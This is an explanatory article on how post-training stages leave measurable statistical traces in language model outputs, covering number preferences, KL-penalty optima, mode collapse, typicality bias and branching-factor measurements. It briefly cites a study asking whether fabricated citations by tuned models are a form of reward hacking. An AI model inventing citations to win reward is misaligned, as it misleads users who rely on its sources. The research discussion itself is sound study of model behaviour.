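# Statistical fingerprints that post-training leaves on language model outputs

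## Post-training and the traces it can leave in text

Developers first train a large language model on a very large body of documents to predict which words are likely to come next. The result, called a base model, only continues whatever text it receives. To turn it into an assistant, developers train it further on example answers, on judgments about which of two answers is better and, more recently, on problems whose solutions a program can check. This second stage, called post-training, also leaves regularities in the model's writing that researchers can measure. These regularities may reveal something about how developers trained a model even when they have published little about it.

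For example, when a user asks a post-trained model for a random integer from 1 to 10, the most likely answer is usually 7. On wider ranges, one answer can be almost certain. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) computed that post-training raised the probability of Google's Gemma 3 4B answering 17, on the range 1 to 30, from 0.03 to 0.9996. A fair draw would give roughly 0.03. Google presumably did not intend to train this preference into the model.

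### From probabilities to text

Language models write in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. A decoder, the software around the model, then picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Picking the token at random according to the probabilities is called sampling. Because of this randomness, one sampled answer is weak evidence about the model, and an investigator needs either many answers or the probabilities themselves.

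Users and companies can adjust the decoder. Its best-known setting is the temperature $T$, which changes the probability $p_i$ of each token to

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At $T = 1$ the decoder uses these probabilities unchanged. At $T = 0.5$ they become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at $T = 2$ about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. At $T = 0$ the decoder always picks the most likely token. With top-p, another common setting, the decoder samples only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. At $T = 1$ and $p = 0.85$, the third token would never appear.

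### What each stage of post-training optimises

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows how post-training changes a model's response to a single prompt. The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B continued "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush's name, then moved on to an internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) made from that base model, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

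Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses. The model still predicts the next token, but developers normally score only its predictions of the response tokens, so it learns to write answers and not questions. Much of the example text now comes from other models, so a model can pick up another model's habits at this stage. Tülu 3's SFT data, for instance, drew on GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B.

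In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people or another AI model compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model to these comparisons. The reward model gives each whole response a single score. The language model then generates responses, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers usually subtract a KL penalty from this score. The penalty grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of the reference model, which is the model that training started from, and a coefficient, β, sets its size. Some recipes omit the penalty. For example, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) note in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* that the reinforcement learning stage of Ai2's OLMo 3 has none.

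Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of comparisons without a separate reward model. It makes the preferred response in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one, again measured against a reference model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or code passes its tests.

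Developers combine these methods in different orders and amounts. Tülu 3 went through SFT on about a million examples, then preference training on about a million pairs, then RLVR on only about ten thousand prompts. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, alternated between SFT and much heavier reinforcement learning. Lambert reports that several developers now train a set of specialist models and merge their skills by distillation, with the specialists serving as teachers for a single student model. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had nine such specialists. An odd habit in such a student model could come from its own rewards or from any of its teachers.

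### What counts as a fingerprint

Here, a fingerprint is a statistical regularity in a model's outputs that arises from its training without anyone planting it. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) call these regularities "natural fingerprints" in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* and distinguish them from deliberate marks. One kind of deliberate mark is a watermark, which is added during generation. The decoder biases its choice of tokens in a hidden pattern that a matching detector can later find, so the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, need not change. Developers can also plant an ownership mark in the weights by training the model to give a secret response to a secret prompt. They can later use that prompt to show that a suspected copy is theirs.

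Traces of post-training are hard to separate from traits that the base model already had. Suzuki and colleagues had six base models of about seven billion parameters each continue the openings of web pages, then trained a classifier to identify which model wrote each text. It was right 85.0% of the time, compared with 16.7% for random guessing. Some of the features that helped it resemble habits people associate with chatbots. Markdown heading marks helped identify Mistral's base model and a bullet character helped identify Qwen2's, though neither model had gone through post-training. The researchers also trained three small models on identical data, changing only the random seed, and a classifier could still identify the source 46% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

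So a distinctive habit may be older than post-training, which may leave it alone or exaggerate it. For example, West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, asked the Llama 3.1 base model and four post-trained versions of it for integers from 0 to 10. The base model already answered 7 most often, by a modest margin, and post-training strengthened this preference.

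### What each comparison can show

Researchers look for fingerprints by comparing a post-trained model with its base model, with human writing or with other post-trained models. Only the comparison with the base model isolates post-training, because the two models share the same architecture, token vocabulary and pretraining.

If a developer releases a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, after each training stage, researchers can see at which stage a habit appears. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, asked twelve checkpoints 900 questions about law, science and medicine. For OLMo 2 13B, the share of answers with at least one citation was 5.3% in the base model, 54.9% after SFT, 76.1% after DPO and 76.3% in the final release. Most of the increase therefore came with SFT, and almost none came after DPO. Naboulsi points out that part of the first jump arises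 because base models often fail to do what a prompt asks. A rise at one stage also doesn't prove that the stage's method caused it, because the data change along with the method and each stage starts from the model the previous one produced. To establish the cause, researchers would have to retrain the model with only one ingredient changed.

Comparing model output with human writing can instead show whether readers would find the text unusual. In *Not X, but When*, Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) studied the Mandarin equivalent of "not X, but Y", which Chinese readers regard as a sign of machine writing. Five commercial models used it at 2.5 to 9.2 times the rate in a human reference set of forum answers, examination responses, student essays and dialogues. However, the human writers were answering different prompts, and the comparison cannot show whether the habit came from pretraining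 or post-training.

The two comparisons give different results in the same study. The construction became more common between the base model and the SFT checkpoint in each of five open lineages, and it rose again in both lineages that had a DPO checkpoint. Yet ten of the twelve open checkpoints used it fewer than 0.5 times per 10,000 characters, against 0.94 in the human reference. Someone looking only for excess over human writing would have missed the increase. Evidence from small open models also may not carry over to commercial models, since those in the study used the construction at least 2.4 times per 10,000 characters.

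Comparing post-trained models with one another helps identify which model wrote a text. But unless the models share a base, any difference between them may come from pretraining, model size or even the random seed, as the classifier experiments on base models show. West and Potts compared Meta's own post-training of Llama 3.1 with three stages of the Tülu recipe applied to the same base, so the differences they found among those models must come from post-training.

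### Open lineages and levels of access

Most commercial developers do not release a base model alongside the assistant they sell. According to Naboulsi, when outsiders can reach a model only through a company's interface, they cannot separate the effect of post-training from the model's other characteristics. Most of the evidence therefore comes from a few open lineages, each consisting of a base model and the checkpoints saved after each stage of its post-training.

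Three open model families, Tülu 3, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, recur throughout the literature. Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1, and Ai2 post-trained it into Tülu 3 and published the SFT, DPO and RLVR checkpoints. For OLMo 2, Ai2 also built the base model, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) lists the weights, full training data, code, logs and thousands of intermediate checkpoints as released. OLMo 3 also has several lines of post-training from one base model: Think, which reasons at length before answering; Instruct, which answers directly; and RL-Zero, which applies reinforcement learning to the base model without SFT. The Think and Instruct lines are not fully independent, since the SFT stage of Instruct starts from the SFT checkpoint of Think.

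The chains of checkpoints in *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) are a narrow sample, because almost all of them come from Ai2. The exception is Hugging Face's Zephyr. OLMo 2's post-training also follows practices from Tülu 3, so agreement between the two lineages could reflect a shared recipe as easily as a general law. More lineages are becoming available, though. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), from a Swiss project, offers a separate checkpoint for each stage, and *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) announces a similar release. *Represented but misread* (2026) already uses Apertus alongside OLMo. The Apertus lineage is especially useful because its 8B model went through reinforcement learning before DPO, the reverse of the order in Tülu 3.

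A further difficulty is that base-model training increasingly includes instruction data. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) say they deliberately added instruction data and written-out reasoning to the last part of the base model's training to prepare it for post-training. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) finds that a growing number of mainstream models do the same. Comparing a post-trained model with such a base probably understates how much instruction data has changed the model overall.

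What an investigator can measure also depends on access:

- With text only, the investigator can count words and formats or ask the same question many times. Rare events need many samples. A hundred answers estimate a probability of 0.03 with a standard error of about 0.017, too coarse to tell 0.03 from 0.05.
- With token probabilities, the investigator can calculate how likely an answer is without sampling it. Ansari obtained the whole distribution over the integers from 1 to 100 with at most 200 short runs of a model. Closed models generally do not reveal the probabilities that this requires.
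- With the weights, the investigator can run every checkpoint under the same conditions, control the exact prompt, inspect the model's internal activity and train it further.
- With the training data, the investigator can check whether a habit was already there. Peng and colleagues found the "not X, but Y" construction more often in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones, in the preference data of both Tülu 3 and OLMo 2.

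### Confounders

Even a comparison between a model and its own base can mislead, because the two rarely run under identical conditions. Post-trained models are normally prompted with a chat template, a fixed format in which special markers show who is speaking. Base models have usually not learned this format, so researchers give them plain text to continue. Ansari gave base models two worked examples that ended where a number had to come next, and began the tuned models' replies with "Answer: " so that their number would fall in the same position. Without such adjustments, the measurement can fail completely. With its default template, Qwen3-0.6B has a 0.9997 probability of beginning its reply with a marker that opens a block of reasoning, which leaves almost no probability for a bare number at that point.

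A base model's preferences also depend on how the prompt is worded. Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, tried 100 lead-ins to the same random choice, some playful and some formal, on OLMo 2 and on Llama 3.1 with its Tülu 3 checkpoints. The base models' preferences varied widely with the lead-in, but after SFT they were nearly the same across lead-ins. A base model therefore has no single distribution to compare against, and the result of a study that uses one prompt may partly reflect that prompt.

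Decoding settings can create or hide a trace. Their effect was small in most of Ansari's tests. At temperature 1, setting top-p to 0.95 moved a median of 3.5% of the probability further from a uniform distribution. But for Qwen3-0.6B at temperature 0.7, the same top-p raised the probability of the favourite number from 0.58 to 0.80 on one computer and from 0.58 to 0.68 on another. Karouzos and colleagues ran every OLMo 3 checkpoint at temperature 0.6, which makes the comparison fair, but the base model's recommended temperature is 1.0.

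A system prompt is the instructions a model receives before the user's first message. It may contain the date, a persona or rules about style, and companies may add instructions that users never see. If a commercial model keeps producing bulleted lists, the cause could be a line in its system prompt rather than its training. Researchers can remove the system prompt or hold it constant when they study a model with open weights, but they may be unable to tell which is the cause in a closed product.

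Longer answers contain more of almost everything, so researchers normally report rates per word or per character. These rates do not help when the habit being measured depends on how much the model has been told to write. Naboulsi therefore included a prompt that asked for a thorough answer of several paragraphs and did not mention sources. Across the twelve checkpoints, this prompt raised the average number of citations per answer only from 0.87 to 0.97, whereas an explicit request for citations raised it to 1.48. A reasoning model's working can be far longer than its answer, so Karouzos and colleagues removed the working before measuring anything.

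## What the training objectives predict about outputs

Each post-training method optimises a known quantity, so researchers can calculate what a perfectly trained model would write before they measure a real one. The objective is enough to explain any habits that match the calculation, and any mismatch must come from the data, the training run or the decoding settings.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

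Let $\pi(y\mid x)$ be the probability that a model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ be the same probability for the reference model. RLHF with a KL penalty maximises

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y\mid x) \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The first sum is the average reward, and the second is the KL divergence from the reference model. To find the maximum, define a new distribution

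$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this equation for $r$ and substituting the result into $J$ gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

Training cannot change the first term. The divergence in the second term is never negative, and it is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. The best possible model is therefore $\pi^*$, which multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is that response's reward.

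In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) treat this as updating a belief, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. They also show that without the penalty, the optimum puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or on several if they tie.

DPO targets the same optimum because it fits a model of this form directly to the preference pairs. RLVR targets it only when training includes the penalty, as the RLHF Book's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* notes.

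Some evidence suggests that real models come close to this form. If they do, the average reward in large samples from a tuned model should trade off linearly against the average log-probability under the reference model. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024) derived this prediction in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* and found the trade-off in both toy models and open RLHF-tuned models.

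### Small rewards and large habits

For any two responses, $Z$ cancels and the ratio of their probabilities is

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}\right).$$

A fixed difference in reward therefore multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. Suppose a reward model gives 0.3 more to any response containing a certain word, and the rest of the score does not depend on the word. At β = 0.1, the optimum multiplies the odds of the word appearing by $e^3$, or about 20. A word that appeared in 1% of the reference model's responses would appear in about 17% of the tuned model's.

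Even a slight preference among raters for a word could lead a model to use it conspicuously often. Reward models usually follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference between two rewards sets the probability that a rater picks one response over the other. A difference of 0.3 corresponds to picking the response with the word 57% of the time, which hardly anyone reading the comparisons would notice.

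The same arithmetic can produce the extreme preferences that Ansari measured. Raising the probability of 17 from 0.03 to 0.9996 multiplies its odds by about 80,000, and at β = 0.1 a reward gap of 1.1 would be enough. (Researchers can also run the formula backwards in this way to estimate an unknown reward.)

How much the objective concentrates probability on high-reward outputs depends heavily on β. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, describe 0.001 as a commonly used value. At that setting, a reward gap of only 0.1 between two outputs multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-reward one by $e^{100}$, or more than $10^{43}$. No real training run reaches this optimum, but training moves the model towards it.

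### Variety earns no reward

A reward model scores one response at a time, so the reward cannot depend on how varied the language model's responses are. A model that always tells the same joke, scoring 0.8, gets the same average reward as a model that tells a hundred different jokes scoring 0.8 each. The training objective distinguishes between them only through the KL penalty, which is weighted by β.

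Suppose the reference model outputs each of a hundred jokes 1% of the time, and one joke scores 0.01 higher than the others. The optimal model outputs that joke 1.1% of the time when β = 0.1 and 99.6% of the time when β = 0.001.

Korbak and colleagues point out that even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and training explored every possible response, pure reward maximisation would still leave the model giving only the single highest-scoring response. People may well want a different joke each time they ask, but a reward that scores each joke separately doesn't measure variety.

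*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum under a KL penalty gives nonzero probability to every response the reference model can produce, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. The proof is correct, but the guarantee is weak in practice. In the joke example at β = 0.001, each of the other 99 jokes would appear about once in 22,000 answers.

### Typicality bias

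So far, nothing determines which answers the reward favours. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that raters systematically favour text that is familiar and easy to process, and that such text is also what a base model finds likely. They call this typicality bias. In their model, a response's reward is its real quality, $u$, plus a bonus for being typical:

$$r = u + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}},$$

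where α is the strength of the bias. (They also allow for noise that depends only on the prompt, which cancels out of the optimum.) Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

$$\pi^* \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{u/\beta}.$$

Among answers of equal quality, the bias raises every reference probability to the power 1 + α/β. Take three equally good answers with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and suppose α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, so that the power is 3. Cubing the probabilities and rescaling them gives about 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. The effective number of choices, which is the exponential of the entropy, falls from 2.8 to 1.9. (The branching factor applies the same idea to individual tokens.)

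The effect resembles lowering the temperature to 1/3, except that it acts on whole responses and is built into the model. Post-training should therefore also exaggerate the base model's existing preferences, as West and Potts found with the number 7.

To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Across 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, the response with the higher probability under a base model tended to score higher on helpfulness. The estimate of α was 0.57 with probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with those from GLM 4.5, each with an uncertainty of 0.07.

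This is good evidence that raters' scores rise with typicality, but it doesn't establish how strong the effect is in training. The responses in each pair were equally correct, but the more typical one may also have been clearer or better organised. The researchers also fitted α to the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response, so 0.57 can't be put directly into the exponent. They used the base model's probabilities, but in practice the reference model is usually an SFT checkpoint.

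### Recovering the lost variety

If post-training has only made some answers much more likely than others, the model should still be able to produce the others. Zhang and colleagues tried to bring them out with a prompting method they call verbalized sampling. The user asks for five jokes about coffee, each with its probability, instead of one. They reason that the most typical response to a request for one joke is a stereotyped joke, but to a request for a distribution it is a varied set.

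The researchers tested this on poems written by Tülu 3 70B, measuring diversity by how much the poems' embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning) differed. After DPO, ordinary prompting kept 23.8% of the base model's diversity, compared with 66.8% for verbalized sampling. The method also worked on questions with many valid answers. When asked to name a US state, models given ordinary prompts mostly answered California or Texas. Under verbalized sampling, the probabilities Claude 4 Sonnet wrote for the states were close to the states' frequencies in a public pretraining corpus.

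The probabilities in verbalized sampling may not matter much. Human judges rated the dissimilarity of pairs of jokes on a scale from 1 to 4, and the average was 1.83 with ordinary prompts, 2.93 when the prompt asked for a plain list and 3.01 with verbalized sampling. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also found little difference between verbalized sampling and asking for all the answers at once. With a limit of 100 answers and the instruction in the user's prompt, verbalized sampling raised coverage from 92.4% to 93.8% for an 8B Llama model but lowered it from 92.8% to 87.2% for GPT-4o.

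Post-training leaves much of the variety in the model, but that variety does not appear when the model is prompted for a single answer. Recovering it with a different prompt does not show that typicality bias hid it, because any cause that left the alternatives in the model would allow the same recovery.

### Does the direction of KL matter?

A common explanation for lost diversity blames the kind of divergence that reinforcement learning minimises. KL divergence is not symmetric. For a target distribution $p$ and a model $q$, the two directions are

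$$\text{forward: } \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}, \qquad \text{reverse: } \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}.$$

Textbooks illustrate the difference between forward and reverse KL by fitting a single bell curve to a target with two peaks. Forward KL averages over the target, so it heavily penalises a model that misses a peak. The best curve spreads across both peaks and the valley between them, which is why people call forward KL mode-covering. Reverse KL averages over the model's own outputs and heavily penalises those that are unlikely under the target. The best curve covers one peak and misses the other, so people call reverse KL mode-seeking.

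The rewritten form of $J$ shows that maximising reward under the usual penalty means minimising a reverse KL to $\pi^*$. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore attributes the loss of diversity in RLVR to mode-seeking, and *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) calls the choice of divergence a neglected key to the problem.

GX-Chen and colleagues disagree. The textbook contrast arises because a single bell curve cannot match a two-peaked target, so it has to compromise. A language model is flexible enough to match almost any distribution over responses, and at a perfect match both divergences are zero. What matters then is whether the target itself has several peaks. They argue that under common settings it does not:

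- When two answers are equally likely under the reference model but their rewards differ slightly, a small β gives nearly all the probability to the higher-scoring one.
- When two answers earn the same reward, as correct answers normally do in RLVR, they keep the ratio they had in the reference model. If one correct method was nine times as common as another, it stays nine times as common at every β.
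- When a rarer answer earns more, β decides which one wins. In one simulation, the answers had rewards of 0.75 and 1.0 and reference log-probabilities of −4.05 and −5.95. The formula puts the tipping point at β ≈ 0.132, and the trained model did switch between 0.15 and 0.10.

Reversing the direction of the penalty does not remove the problem. With a forward KL penalty the optimum becomes

$$\pi_{\text{fwd}}(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)},$$

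where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Equal rewards again leave the reference model's ratios unchanged. In the example of the hundred jokes at β = 0.001, the slightly better joke would take about 90% of the answers, compared with 99.6% under the reverse penalty. The forward penalty is gentler here, but the target still has one peak.

Li and colleagues report that their alternative raised the quality of solutions to a set of hard optimisation problems from 40.1% to 43.9% of a near-optimal baseline. But their method also changes the target, by adding a term that pulls the model towards a distribution in which equally rewarded answers are equally likely, however rare they were in the reference model. The improvement is therefore equally consistent with GX-Chen and colleagues' explanation.

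GX-Chen and colleagues tested their explanation by changing only the rewards. Their method raises the reward of good but unlikely answers just enough to make all the good answers equally likely at the optimum. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to output 1 or 2, rewarding both equally. With the ordinary reward, all but one run ended up producing a single number, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured. With the adjusted reward, many runs produced the two numbers about equally often. The method worked with both forward and reverse KL in their experiments.

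Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced diversity less in a more realistic test with open-ended questions. The average number of distinct answers fell from 4.01 to between 3.88 and 3.96, a drop well within the margin of error.

### Collapse during training

The experiment with 1 and 2 illustrates the formula but also poses a problem for it. At the optimum, equal rewards should have left the two numbers in their original proportions, but in nearly every run the model stopped producing one of them entirely. Something during training must have pushed the models further from those proportions than the optimum requires.

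Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, identify a feedback loop that could do this. They consider an idealised model that chooses directly among a set of outcomes and improves its average reward in very small steps. If $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $i$, and its advantage $a_i$ is its reward minus the current average reward, then

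$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j.$$

Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, and the other half of the model's answers are wrong. If correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones earn 0, the average reward is 0.5 and both correct answers have an advantage of 0.5. The right-hand side is 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05, so the gap between the two correct answers widens even though they earn the same reward. The more common answer appears more often in the samples, so training reinforces it more often.

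Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is unavoidable when training maximises expected reward, and that a KL penalty only counteracts it. However, the loop weakens once a model becomes accurate, because the advantages of correct answers shrink as wrong answers disappear and reach zero if every answer earns the same reward. A KL penalty also pulls the model back towards $\pi^*$, though only weakly when β is small. Their conclusion applies most directly to recipes without a KL penalty, such as the reinforcement learning stage of OLMo 3.

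One proposed way to keep a model from settling on a single outcome is to divide each reward by how often its outcome appears among the sampled answers. GRPO is a widely used algorithm that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt. In a test on a small grid with four equally good regions, GRPO settled on one, while the version with divided rewards found all four.

Training may similarly narrow a model's methods of reasoning. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, group solutions into strategies according to whether training strengthens them together. They prove that, under their assumptions, common RLVR algorithms move nearly all the probability onto one strategy. They also prove that a fixed KL penalty cannot prevent this when the reward gap is large enough relative to the penalty's coefficient β. In their experiments, accuracy eventually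 dropped sharply under five training recipes, including one with a KL penalty.

### What imitation should copy

SFT minimises the average of $-\log q(y\mid x)$ over example responses, where $q$ is the model. If the examples come from a distribution $p$, this average equals the entropy of $p$ plus the forward KL from $p$ to $q$. Training cannot change the entropy of the data, so the loss is lowest when $q = p$. If half the examples open with a greeting, half of an ideal model's responses will too. SFT's optimum has no β or exponential to turn a slight preference into a strong one.

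In theory, then, any narrowing during SFT must come from narrow data or imperfect fitting. Narrow data are a plausible cause, because a model that faithfully imitates other models' answers would also copy their narrowness. This may partly explain why Tülu 3 70B lost more diversity during SFT than during DPO in the poem test.

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, studied imperfect fitting. They measured the collision probability $C$, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match, and proved that

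$$|C(p) - C(q)| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}.$$

If the divergence is 0.01, the two collision probabilities can differ by at most 0.1. With limited data, the error can make a model either less or more varied than its data.

They then fine-tuned four small instruction-tuned models on human answers to three large opinion surveys. Before this training, three of the models gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. After about 3,000 examples, all four were within 10% of the human level on every survey. Training on fewer examples sometimes moved a model further from the human level. Qwen3.5-2B started near that level, rose to 2.2 times it on one survey and then fell back. On programming problems, two of the models initially gave more varied solutions than human programmers and two gave less varied ones. Fine-tuning moved all four towards the human level.

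A survey answer is an easy case because it is a single choice from a short list. In a long text, divergence adds up across tokens. An average of 0.01 per token comes to 5 over 500 tokens. The bound is then greater than 1, which makes it uninformative because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

Long texts do turn out to be harder. Rosmine's *Fixing LLM writing with Distribution Fine Tuning*, a 2026 blog post, describes fine-tuning Qwen3 models on 185,000 cleaned web documents and comparing their output with documents held back from training. One measure was the share of texts in which three consecutive sentences began with the same word; another was the share containing non-English characters. The results for the SFT models were:

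| Source of text | Three sentences in a row with the same first word | Non-English characters |
|---|---|---|
| Human documents | 17.4% | 0.1% |
| SFT, temperature 0.7 | 53.3% | 1% |
| SFT, temperature 0.8 | 43.8% | 3.2% |
| SFT, temperature 0.9 | 29.9% | 9.1% |
| SFT, temperature 1.0 | 16.3% | 36.5% |

The theory applies at temperature 1. At that setting the models were no more repetitive than people, but more than a third of their texts contained stray characters. The models gave too much probability to characters that should almost never appear. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of such an error per token would affect 39% of 500-token texts. SFT also trains a model only on prefixes from the examples, so after its own mistake it must continue from text unlike anything in the training data.

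Lowering the temperature removed most of the stray characters but made the writing repetitive. At 0.8, the models also overused common words. "The" was 90% more frequent at the start of a sentence than in human text, and "was" was 49% more frequent overall. So much of the narrowing in this experiment came from lowering the temperature to compensate for imperfect fitting. Two caveats are that the starting models had already been through Qwen's own post-training, which may have left other patterns in their outputs, and that Rosmine sells a competing training method.

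The table below sets out the trace that each objective predicts.

| Objective | Optimum | Predicted trace |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | The distribution of the example responses | The habits and variety of the data, plus errors from imperfect fitting |
| RLHF with a KL penalty, or DPO | Reference probability × exp(reward/β) | Slight preferences become frequent words and formats; variety falls as β shrinks |
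| The same, with typicality bias | Reference probabilities also raised to the power 1 + α/β | The base model's favourite answers become more dominant |
| RLVR with a KL penalty | Correct answers gain probability but keep their reference proportions | Rare correct solutions never catch up with common ones |
| Reward maximisation without a penalty | Any mixture of the highest-scoring responses | Drift towards whichever good answer was already most common |

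## Loss of entropy in next-token predictions

Post-trained models usually concentrate their probability on fewer next tokens than their base models do. Researchers can measure this from the probabilities without interpreting the text.

### Token entropy and the branching factor

If a model gives each possible next token $v$ a probability $p_v$, the entropy at that point is

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v.$$

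Entropy is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms, and it is zero when one token is certain. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give an entropy of 0.90 nats. Since $e^{0.90}$ is about 2.5, the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 2.5 tokens.

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, apply the same idea to whole responses. For a response of $N$ tokens to a prompt $x$, the branching factor is

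$$B(x) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} H(Y_t \mid x, Y_{<t})\right),$$

where each term averages the entropy at position $t$ over everything the model might have written before it. There are far too many possible texts to compute this exactly, so the researchers sampled 50 responses per prompt, at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. For short responses, they calculated the entropy at every position, averaged it along each response and then across responses, and took the exponential. For long responses they used a cheaper substitute, the negative log-probability of the token that the decoder actually picked. The two quantities have the same expected value at each position, and their differences are uncorrelated between positions, so the average difference shrinks as the response gets longer.

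Small samples miss rare continuations, so these estimates of the branching factor are probably too low. The estimates also depend on how a model splits text into tokens, which makes raw comparisons between model families unreliable. With top-p 0.9, a token with a probability of 0.95 becomes the only option, so the measured entropy is zero when the true value is at least 0.2 nats. This truncation probably makes post-trained models look somewhat more certain than they are.

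The branching factor also doesn't show where the choices occur. A model has a branching factor of 2 whether it has two options at each of two steps or four options at the first step and one at the second.

### The size of the fall

Yang and colleagues compared base and post-trained models from Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 families on tasks including exam questions, news articles, stories, and writing that had to avoid certain words. Post-training typically divided the branching factor by two to five. The difference was largest in the first few tokens, where it could fall from about 12 to about 1.2. Post-training had a larger effect than model size, model generation, or the amount of information in the prompt.

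The branching factor also tended to decline over the course of a response, in both base and post-trained models. When the researchers replaced the text so far with random tokens, the branching factor jumped and then generally began to fall again. A fair comparison between two models therefore has to measure both at the same position in the response.

Decoding settings often matter less when a model has fewer plausible tokens to choose from. On science and mathematics questions, moving from temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.9 to unrestricted sampling at temperature 1 lowered the accuracy of the Llama 3 70B base model from 78.0% to 63.5%, but that of the Instruct version only from 78.5% to 75.9%. The effect was weaker in smaller models. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct still fell from 63.0% to 50.5%.

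The evidence on which stage causes the fall is mixed. On story writing, SFT reduced the branching factor of OLMo 2 7B by 42.3% and DPO reduced it by 20.5%, but for the 13B model the reductions were 14.9% and 25.6%. In a separate open pipeline, SFT lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35. Starting from that checkpoint, DPO and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, each lowered it to 2.17. An outsider could not have used the branching factor to tell which of these two methods the developers had used.

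### The nudging test

Yang and colleagues suspect that post-training mainly steers a model towards stock openings such as "Sure", after which the base model would also be confident. To test this, they had the Llama 3 70B base model write responses. Whenever its most likely token had a low probability, the smaller Llama 3 8B Instruct supplied a single word. Most of these words came early in the response, and the base model's branching factor then dropped quickly on general instructions and more slowly, but still considerably, on exam questions.

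The test shows that the base model already had confident continuations and that a few words can elicit them, but not that post-training only selects among them. The words came from a post-trained model, so post-training still determined which continuation followed. These words also replaced the base model's choices where it was least certain, which could lower entropy whatever their style. To isolate the effect of assistant-like wording, researchers would need to compare it with equally decisive words in another style.

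A more direct test is to give a base model and its post-trained version the same text. If post-training only changed which text the model writes, the two should make similar predictions. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) ran this comparison with Llama 3.1 70B. The Instruct model had clearly lower entropy on its own responses than on other models' responses to the same prompts, while the base model showed almost no such difference on the same texts. So post-training had also changed the model's predictions on a given text.

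### Entropy depends on role and authorship

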